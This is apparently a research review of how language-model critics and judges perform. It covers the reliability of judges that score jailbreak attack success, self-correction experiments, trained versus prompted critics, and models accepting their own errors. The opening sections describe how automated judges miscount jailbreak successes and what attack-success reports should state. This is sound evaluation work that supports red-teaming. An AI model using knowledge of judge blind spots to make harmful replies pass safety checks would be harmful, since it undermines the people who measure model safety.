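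These results and those of *A Coin Flip for Safety* can both be correct, because agreement depends heavily on which replies people check. Most replies to harmful requests are plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If one reply in ten is doubtful, a judge that guesses on those and gets the rest right will still be right 95% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* removed most of the easy cases by keeping only replies that one judge had already flagged.

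Raw agreement with human labels can be misleading when few replies are harmful. In Wan and colleagues' counts, OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 45 others. It still agreed with the human labels on 92% of the 1,040 replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%.

A sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies avoids that problem, and the one in *Attention-Guided Reward* was nearly balanced. But its three annotators almost never disagreed, so the cases were probably clear. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two annotators agreed on only 76% of a balanced sample, so no judge could have matched both of them on every reply. The judge agreed with each of them on about 82%.

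Better judges may also explain part of the gap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested specialised safety models from 2024, while the reassuring studies mostly used general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's comparison, GPT-5.2 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless replies) of 92%. How well it would do on the replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is unknown. But the HarmBench classifier also reached 92% in Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's comparison and did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the choice of replies must explain much of the difference.

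These checks cover single replies, while many success rates count goals. In Ma and colleagues' sample, the judge flagged 47 replies and the first annotator flagged 42. They disagreed on only five, so all five were false positives. The annotator considered 58 replies harmless, which makes the false positive rate about 9%. One of Ma and colleagues' experiments allows ten queries per goal. At that error rate, if errors were independent, a target that never failed would appear to fail on about 59% of goals. The real figure is surely lower, because judges rarely misread a plain refusal, but 95% agreement on single replies doesn't show how much lower.

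In most of these checks, the judge's errors are mostly failed attacks counted as successes. This was true of all four disagreements in *SynChain* and all five in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where the judge matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies. In the latter study, the high overall agreement hid a large error in one condition, where the judge had reported a 32.3% success rate but people found far fewer successes.

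A judge that makes similar errors for every target model can still rank the models correctly. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that five annotators gave slightly lower success rates than the judge but ranked the models in the same order. Large differences between models are therefore fairly reliable. A difference of a few points, or a low but nonzero success rate for a very resistant model, may be entirely due to judge error.

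### What a reported rate must state

Chouldechova and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues and Gao all make recommendations for reporting, which overlap a good deal. Taken together, they require anyone who publishes an attack success rate to state:

- what counts as success, whether that is the absence of a refusal, compliance with the request or usable harmful content, and the score a reply needs
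- whether the percentage counts goals or attempts, how many attempts each goal received, and what made the search stop
- which requests the attacker used, and why complying with them would be harmful
- the judge's model, version and instructions, and whether the same judge also guided the attack
- how often the judge misses harmful replies and flags harmless ones, measured against human labels for each target and attack, and how the researchers chose the replies for that check
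- how often the unmodified request succeeds on the same target, with the same settings and the same number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues would also report the success rate at several budgets, so that readers can see how much of the success comes from repeated attempts. When the judge has flagged only a few dozen replies, people can read them all and report how many were harmful.

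## Before-and-after experiments on critique and revision

Experiments on critique can often avoid the problems with judges by using mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions, which have known answers. Researchers score a model's first answers, add a critique, let the model revise, and score the revised answers. Some of the early results looked excellent but depended on information that a model wouldn't have in real use.

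### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one frozen model as both generator and critic for up to four rounds, keeping all earlier versions and feedback in its prompt. They gave the model worked examples of useful feedback, which identified a specific fault and suggested a change.

They tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The results for GPT-4 were:

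| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue figures are preference rates, not accuracies. Evaluators compared the first reply with the revised one and preferred the revision 74.6% of the time, so the two figures add up to 100. The 49.2-point gain that Madaan and colleagues report is the difference between those two rates. Two equally good replies would have scored 50 each.

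Scores in mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key, hardly improved with any of the three models. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points, so finding the errors seems to have been the main obstacle.

The content of the feedback did matter on other tasks. ChatGPT made 23.9% of programs faster on its first attempt. That share rose to 24.8% when it revised without feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback.

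### What happened without the answer key

Papers on two related methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains on reasoning problems. Both methods used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so they revised only wrong answers. This sets the false alarm rate to zero in the gain formula given earlier.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reproduced those gains and then repeated the experiment without the answer key. The model answered, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. They tested models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (five-option questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, which the models here had to recall from memory).

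| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with the key deciding when to stop | Revised twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

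Every gain turned into a loss. Random guessing would explain most of the largest gain, GPT-3.5's on CommonsenseQA. When the first choice is known to be wrong, two random guesses among the other four options will include the right one half the time, which would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions from each of the first two sets, so its drop on CommonsenseQA amounts to four questions. GPT-3.5's large drop on the same test is a much firmer result because it comes from all 1,221 questions. The researchers attribute the losses to the models' inability to tell whether their own reasoning was correct.

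Huang and colleagues objected to *Self-Refine* for a different reason. In the task with up to 30 concepts, the critique mostly supplied an instruction missing from the first prompt, because the feedback prompt described more fully what the sentence had to contain. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the result from 53.0% to 61.1% and took seven calls to the model. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8%, and self-correction then reduced it to 75.1%.

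This criticism covers one of the seven tasks and does not address whether people preferred the revised dialogue. The two papers hardly disagree on mathematics, because *Self-Refine* had also found almost no improvement there.

### Neutral prompts

The harm depended partly on how the researchers worded the review prompt. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when they told it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when they asked it to verify the answer and explain.

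Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, built their reply on this. They argued that a request to find problems hints that the answer is wrong, and that self-correction works under two conditions: a neutral prompt and a temperature of zero. They tested four versions with GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA:

| First answer | Review | Before | After |
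|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Verdict, then reasons | 75.92% | 76.00% |
| With reasoning | Reasons, then verdict | 75.92% | 76.49% |
| Without reasoning | Verdict, then reasons | 75.35% | 74.77% |
| Without reasoning | Reasons, then verdict | 75.35% | 75.92% |

The best result is a gain of seven questions out of 1,221, and the first row is a gain of one. These gains only weakly support the title. The experiment does show that a neutral prompt can prevent the collapse in accuracy that Huang and colleagues saw on this test. Temperature probably matters less than the prompt, because Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero, and both still lost accuracy.

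The last row suggests that when self-correction helps, it does so by giving the model a second chance to reason. A model that answered without reasoning, then reasoned in its review, did exactly as well as it would have if it had reasoned the first time. A model that already reasons at length before answering needs this second chance less.

### Newer models

Models released since then do better, at least where they can check their work. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revisit their own answers without any outside help. One test was SAT, in which the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The table covers two of the model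 families, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts:

| Model and test | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
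| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, all five models improved, and revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. A model can check an assignment against the formula clause by clause, so it rarely abandons a correct one. Within BBEH, models also tended to improve more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), although language models rated how easy the answers were to check.

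On the exam, Haiku seems to have been answering afresh more than correcting its first answers. It changed 77% of its few right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose slightly because it had so many wrong answers to change. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues, Haiku replaced its clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell.

The Gemini Pro models were the strongest tested and gained only one to three points on these three tests. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while reasoning, leaving fewer errors for a second pass to fix. They did not compare revision with other uses of the same computation, so even the large gains on SAT don't show that critique was the best use of the extra call.

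Running a program gives a model information it can't get by rereading the code. Unlike an answer key, this feedback is also available in practice. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models received the results of running their programs and tried again. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over several rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often stalled after one or two.

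*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models received the correct answer and had to revise their own. Accuracy was lower when reasoning was longer, in both ordinary models and reasoning models.

### Critiquing another model's answer

Having a model review its own work is a poor test of critique in general, because the model may lack the knowledge needed to spot its mistakes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots. A separate critic might not share them.

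CriticBench, an older benchmark for comparing critics, scores a critique only on whether it correctly judged the answer right or wrong. Human evaluators rated 30% of a sample of those critiques as low quality, even though most of these had the correct verdict. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a critique as good if the revised answer is right.

They used eight tests, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions. In self-critique, each model revised its own answers. In cross-critique, it revised answers that other models had written, about half of them right. Tang and colleagues preferred right answers from weak models, whose messier reasoning makes a correct answer harder to recognise. They preferred wrong answers from strong models, whose more detailed reasoning gives a critic more to work with. The averages were:

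| Model | Its own first answers | After self-critique | After cross-critique (starting at 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Tang and colleagues report gains of 5 to 16 points for cross-critique, compared with changes between −5 and +3 for self-critique. But cross-critique starts from a 50% baseline, which leaves more errors to fix than the model's own answers do in self-critique.

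The critic also wrote the revised answer, so it could improve on a bad solution just by solving the problem again. The first column shows how well each model solves the problems alone, and four of the six did worse than that when given a solution they hadn't written. GPT-4o, for example, got more answers right by solving the problems directly than by correcting these solutions.

o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, is also the only one that gained from self-critique. Two odd baselines account for that gain. On College Math, its first answers were right only 20.1% of the time, when the other models scored at least 40%, and on ARC, a set of science questions, it scored 68.1% when the others scored at least 86%. Self-critique brought both results up to roughly the level of the other models. The cause may have been something as simple as the format of its first answers. On the remaining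 six tests, self-critique cost o1-mini 2.9 points on average.

All six models lost accuracy from self-critique on two of the multiple-choice tests, MMLU-STEM and GPQA. Qwen's mathematics model lost the most, falling from 86.3% to 50.7% on MMLU-STEM. Multiple-choice questions give a model several plausible answers to switch to, and GPT-3.5's large drop in Huang and colleagues' experiments was also on a multiple-choice test.

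### A contest that rewrites the prompts

Critique can also improve the generator's instructions, so that nobody has to repeat it for every answer. Do, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, did this with the closest prompt-only copy of a generative adversarial network. Their method, adv-ICL, keeps all weights frozen and changes only text:

1. The generator has a prompt with an instruction and a few worked examples. It answers several questions for which the researchers also have a real answer.
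2. The discriminator, a second prompted model, reads each question with an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is real, not generated.
3. A third model, the prompt modifier, writes five variants of the discriminator's instruction. The program keeps the variant that best separates real answers from generated ones, provided it beats the current instruction. It then treats each worked example the same way.
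4. The modifier does the same for the generator's prompt, but now the program keeps the variants that make the discriminator worse.
5. The cycle runs three times, usually with five questions in each.

Both sides play for the same score. If $D(x,y)$ is the discriminator's probability that $y$ is a real answer to question $x$, and $G(x)$ is the generator's answer, the score is

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,G(x))\big)\big]$$

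A discriminator that assigns real answers an 80% probability of being real, and generated ones 30%, scores about −0.58. If it can't tell them apart and assigns 50% to every answer, the score drops to −1.39. A lower score is better for the generator. The discriminator only supplies a number for choosing between prompts and never writes a criticism. Once the prompts are chosen, users keep the generator's prompt and need just one call per question.

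Do and colleagues ran it on 13 tasks: two each in summarising, turning data into text, translation and arithmetic, three in classification, and the broad benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They compared it with the original prompt and five other ways of improving prompts. Two of these chose among rewrites, one by word overlap with a reference answer and the other by how predictable the prompt was to the model. GPS evolved prompts over several generations, APE rewrote only the instruction, and APO had a model criticise the prompt's mistakes and edit the prompt accordingly.

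The table shows four tasks with ChatGPT as the generator. The first two rows report word overlap with a reference text, and the others report accuracy.

| Task | Original prompt | Best rival | adv-ICL | adv-ICL without the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text (WebNLG) | 60.9 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Romanian to English | 78.8 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 69.8 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 64.5 |
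| GSM8K | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.3 | 71.6 |

The gains are modest but consistent. MMLU scores rose by about three points. Repeated runs on these four tasks differed by less than a point.

Without a discriminator, the modifier kept rewriting the prompt but nothing selected the good versions, and the results were often worse than with the original prompt. This shows that selection is necessary, but not that it has to come from an opponent. The other methods are a better comparison for that, since they select in other ways and gained less, but their searches also differ from adv-ICL's in other respects. A cleaner test would keep the discriminator's prompt fixed and improve only the generator's.

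Do and colleagues prove that if the models have unlimited capacity and the modifier can produce every possible prompt, the contest ends with answers indistinguishable from real ones. Real models fell far short of this, and on a small validation set, extending the contest from three rounds to five lowered ChatGPT's GSM8K score from 82.5% to 77.5%.

They also recommend a generator and discriminator of similar ability, because results looked poor when the discriminator was stronger. But the worst of those results came from pairs with a 7-billion-parameter generator, which is weak at arithmetic anyway. Giving the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna a stronger discriminator barely changed its scores.

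The method needs about twenty questions with known answers, so a model can't use it to improve without outside information. Using those answers in advance is legitimate, unlike using the correct answers during a test to decide when to stop.

### Prompted critics and trained ones

A useful critic has to notice when an answer is wrong and give advice that helps fix it. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures these two skills separately, the first by the share of answers the critic correctly judges right or wrong, and the second by what the generator does with the advice.

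Critique-RL reports that training a critic can improve its judgment of correctness at the expense of its advice, or the reverse. A critic rewarded only for the generator's final result became either too cautious, leaving errors in place, or too aggressive, causing right answers to be changed. Critique-RL therefore trains the critic first to judge correctness and then to give helpful advice, while keeping the generator's weights fixed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the generator Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.7% alone, 51.8% with a critic that had only imitated sample critiques, and 58.4% with a fully trained critic. The imitation-trained critic judged 68% of answers correctly, and the fully trained critic judged 85% correctly.

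Both of those critics had some training. For a comparison with a purely prompted critic, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, are more informative. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), rewards a critic according to how often a judge model prefers the revised answer to the original. Five Llama models wrote first answers and revised them after reading a critique. These are the average accuracies after revision:

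| Critic | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No revision (first answers) | 42.1% | 17.1% |
| None, the generator just revises | 54.4% | 22.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 48.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 64.3% | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 44.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained | 65.5% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 58.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 71.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 76.1% | 36.9% |

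The generators' revised answers were better than their first answers with every prompted critic, but they also improved by 12 points on GSM8K when the generators revised without a critique. The two prompted Llama 2 critics produced smaller gains than that, apparently because their advice was a distraction. The prompted Llama 3 8B beat revision without a critique by a few points, and training improved all three smaller critics by 13 to 21 points on GSM8K.

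The best critic in the table had no training in critique, so greater capability can make up for a lack of that training. The critic was also at least as capable as every generator it advised, and it may partly have been passing on its own solutions. Yu and colleagues didn't report its unaided accuracy in this comparison, which would have settled whether it was.

Training a critic to write critiques that look good is much less useful. Yu and colleagues trained the same models on a judge's preferences between critiques, without regard to the revisions. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, the judge preferred the revised answer 75.8% of the time before this training, 72.9% after it, and 84.3% after RCO (counting ties as half). People's preferences between critiques were also a poor guide to the quality of the revisions. They preferred the RCO critic's critiques to the prompted 70B model's by 66% to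 15.5%, but preferred the resulting revisions by only 43% to 23.5%.

Xi and colleagues included a purely prompted critic in one experiment, on summarising news articles. A reward model, which scores text for quality, gave the first summaries 19.69. Revision raised the score to 19.94 with a prompted Qwen2.5-7B as the critic and to 20.81 with the trained version. The trained critic also rated the summaries more accurately: its ratings were off by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.77 for the prompted critic.

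Their test with a reasoning model as the generator is harder to interpret. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 21.6% alone on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, and 29.8% after advice from the critic that had imitated sample critiques. Yet that critic judged only 24.4% of the answers correctly, barely better than the 21.6% it would have got by approving every answer. If it approved most of the right answers, it flagged far too few wrong ones to explain an eight-point gain. Most of the gain probably came from letting the generator try again. Critique-RL doubled the critic's accuracy to 51.1% but raised the generator's final score by only 0.6 points.

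The trained critic outperformed majority voting with the same number of model calls, a comparison that many of these experiments lack. One answer, one critique and one revision take three calls. Xi and colleagues compared this with majority voting by a Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained directly to solve MATH problems. That model scored 52.4% by voting over three answers and 56.8% over twelve, while a single critique and revision reached 58.4%. The generator that received the critique had learned from examples how to use one, so the result doesn't carry over to two models that have only been prompted.

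Training the critic also seems to help over several rounds of revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trained critic that raised the share of programming problems solved from 11.8% after one round to 15.2% after three. Its critiques turned correct solutions into incorrect ones in fewer than 1% of cases. With GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder as the critic, errors accumulated from round to round.

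## Experiments that pair every critic with every generator

A critic may pass a wrong answer because it is a poor critic, because the answer is unusually convincing, or because it makes the same mistake as the generator. A crossed design, in which every model in a group judges its own answers and those of all the others, can separate these explanations, whereas a test of one critic on one generator can't.

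Suppose critic A accepts 80% of its own wrong answers but only 50% of B's. A may be biased toward its own errors, or A's errors may be harder for any critic to spot. If critic B accepts 60% of A's wrong answers and 70% of its own, the second explanation fails, because B rejects a larger share of A's wrong answers than of its own. Each model accepts more of its own wrong answers than the other model does.

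In most of these experiments, the critic only has to decide whether an answer is right.

### What a critic's verdicts are worth

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. In one part of the study, twelve models from four families solved the problems, and each judged the solutions of all twelve. Of the 144 pairings, 12 matched a model with itself, 24 matched different models from the same family, and 108 matched models from different families.

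To score a pairing, they imagined a system that keeps asking the generator for new answers until the critic accepts one. The gain from verification is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's accuracy. Let $p$ be that accuracy, and let the critic object to a share $t$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of right ones, as in the earlier formula for revision. Then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f)+(1-p)(1-t)}-p$$

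For a generator that is right 60% of the time, a critic that catches 60% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones ($t=0.6$, $f=0.1$) raises the share of right answers to 77%, a gain of 17 points. If the critic catches only 30% of the wrong answers and $f$ stays the same, the gain is 6 points. Such differences may not show in a critic's accuracy, as happened with the judges of attacks.

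The formula overestimates the gain from retrying when there are problems the generator can't solve. If a generator always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, the first critic has a calculated gain of 19 points, but retrying can't produce any more right answers. Lu and colleagues checked the measure by letting generators retry up to ten times, and pairings with larger calculated gains improved more. The measure therefore seems good for ranking pairings, though not necessarily for predicting how much they will improve.

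Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when paired with another model from the same family, and most when paired with a model from a different family. More capable models accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Better problem-solving ability thus made a model a more useful critic of other families' answers, but not of its own.

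Across families, the more closely a critic's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers the critic accepted and the smaller the gain. Grouping models by family may understate the effect of using related models, because DeepSeek's small R1 models count as a separate family here even though DeepSeek built them from Qwen and Llama models.

Strong reasoning models may gain little from self-checking because they already check their work while writing a solution. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Stav and colleagues suggested the same explanation for the small gains of the Gemini Pro models. In another comparison, Qwen models gained less from checking themselves and more from checking other families after reasoning training, which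 also supports this explanation.

Gains were also larger for logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

### Accepting one's own errors

The clearest measurement of own-error bias comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put such questions to six small open models and collected 20,394 wrong answers. Each model then judged every wrong answer in a new conversation, without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 verdicts.

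The bias is reported as an odds ratio, which compares a critic's odds of accepting its own wrong answers with its odds of accepting other models' wrong answers. The odds are the number of acceptances per rejection, so a critic that accepts half of all wrong answers has odds of 1. After adjusting for how lenient each critic is and how convincing each generator's errors are, the ratio ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six models. At those two values, a critic that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% and 90% of its own.

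A model might accept its own errors more often because it favours all its own answers, right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues had the models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models did favour their own right answers, but on average their preference was 7.09 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. Much of that difference comes from Gemma 4, at 26 points. The other five models average about 3 points, and two of them favoured their right answers more than their wrong ones. I therefore think most of the bias comes from models accepting whatever they would have answered themselves.

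That would also explain why answering the question afresh helps so little. When the models did this without seeing the wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model work out what visible detail would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from about 73% to 40%, averaged over the five datasets. But the method also rejected more right answers, so average accuracy on right and wrong answers rose only from 56% to 61%.

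Models don't always favour their own work when they choose between texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own output over other models' output. It also cites a study of 20 judges comparing texts of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other. Where quality differs, a preference may be justified, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates family preference from the quality of the answers. Shared mistakes are a more specific problem that a test with texts of equal quality may not reveal.

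### Strong generators hide their errors better

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested every pairing of 15 models as generator and critic, and found that better generators' errors were harder to catch. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. That drop might be partly because both Qwen models come from the same company, but nearly all the critics showed the same trend.

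Weak generators tend to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong generator may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, which gives a critic fewer signs of the error to notice. On harder problems, critics also rejected more correct answers, often after solving the problem themselves for comparison and getting it wrong.

This makes critics most useful to weak and middling generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.5 points below after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. For strong generators, GPT-4o was little better than a critic with 7 billion parameters, because neither caught many errors.

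Proofs are a harder test because a convincing argument can hide a wrong step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used answers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent mathematics competition problems. Experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

Of the 29 critics tested, the weaker ones accepted almost every step as correct. The published averages imply that Llama 3.3 70B caught about 10% of the wrong steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about 44%, while each accepted more than 97% of the correct ones. GPT-5 caught at least 78% of the wrong steps.

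Pandit and colleagues also compared how well the three generators caught their own and one another's errors. All three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most often, while Claude largely failed to catch errors by the other two. Gemini was worst at catching its own errors, as own-error bias would predict. But GPT-5 also caught fewer of Gemini's errors than of its own, so bias can't be the whole explanation, and some models' errors seem to be harder for every critic to catch.

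The researchers are also somewhat encouraged that models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Checking may well be easier than proving, but this result is weak evidence for it. If 58% of the steps in a proof are right, a critic that passes all of them judges 58% correctly, and it can do better by catching just one error without raising a false alarm.

### Wrong answers that models share

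A critic from another company may still make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mostly through multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
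| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose a critic accepts only answers that match its own, and is also wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong. It would accept 30% of the generator's errors at HELM's rate of agreement, and 17% if the two models chose their wrong answers at random.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On HELM, agreement was about 5 points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and about 2 points higher when the models came from the same company. On Hugging Face, company and architecture mattered more. Part of the accuracy effect may come from the questions that good models still get wrong, which may have one especially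 tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

Models from different companies also may not be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

A second model can still be useful if it shares only some of the generator's errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how low a probability a second model assigned to each word of an answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this measure rated a wrong answer as more improbable than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the generator's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. The second model didn't need to be more capable than the generator for this to work on MMLU, though greater capability helped when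 models had to recall facts without options to choose from.

This method uses the second model's probabilities instead of asking it to judge the answer. In a test on school mathematics, asking the second model directly whether the answer was right was much less informative. A model's probabilities may therefore contain useful information about an error that is missing from its written verdict, but outsiders can use that information only if they can see the probabilities.

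### A fresh session or a different model

Handing an answer to another model changes two things, because the new critic has different weights and hasn't seen the conversation that produced the answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tried to separate the effects of these changes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (programs, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each, for a total of 150. Claude reviewed the work in the original conversation or in a new session, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed it too. The experiment had ten conditions and 900 review sessions.

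A program matched each reported fault to the planted errors. The table gives each reviewer's F1 score against those errors. The last column gives the overlap with a review by Claude in a new session, calculated as the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number that at least one of them found.

| Reviewer | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, original conversation | 27.1% | 59.9% |
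| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 28.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 36.5% |

Starting a new session barely changed the score, and Claude didn't find noticeably different errors. Changing the model did reduce the overlap in the errors found. This suggests that switching models helps more than starting a new session for finding errors the first review missed. The choice of model also seems to matter most for the quality of a single review, since the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is far larger than the gap between Claude's two sessions. But Song found no significant difference between any of the outside reviewers and Claude in a new session.

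Combining reviews gave a clearer result. Two new-session reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. These were among the better runs, and other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different reviewers.

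The best reviewer also depended on the type of work being reviewed. Claude in a new session scored highest on programs, with 40.7% to GPT-5.4's 37.2%, but GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials, with 42.1% to Claude's 24.5%.

These figures are tentative for several reasons. The new session changed more than the context, because it also hid the original request from Claude. The matching program relied partly on Korean keywords, although many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted what Claude found. Song also excluded one run of self-reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. The errors were planted, so the results can't show how well a critic catches the mistakes a generator makes naturally.

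### Choosing a critic

The best critic is usually a capable model from a different family than the generator. When no available model is both, the experiments give no fixed rule for how much ability to trade for independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash found errors that Claude missed, but its reviews were worse overall. The practical solution is to measure how many wrong answers each candidate catches and how many right answers it rejects, then calculate the gain.

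That test has to use the generator's own errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that a critic can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. Repeating the check won't fix this. Suppose a critic always accepts a fifth of the generator's wrong answers and accepts each of the others half the time. One check lets through 60% of the errors. Five checks let through 22.5%, compared with 8% if the checks were independent, and further checks can't bring that below 20%. A second critic could bring it lower if it rejects some of the wrong answers that the first always accepts.

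### From a verdict to a better answer

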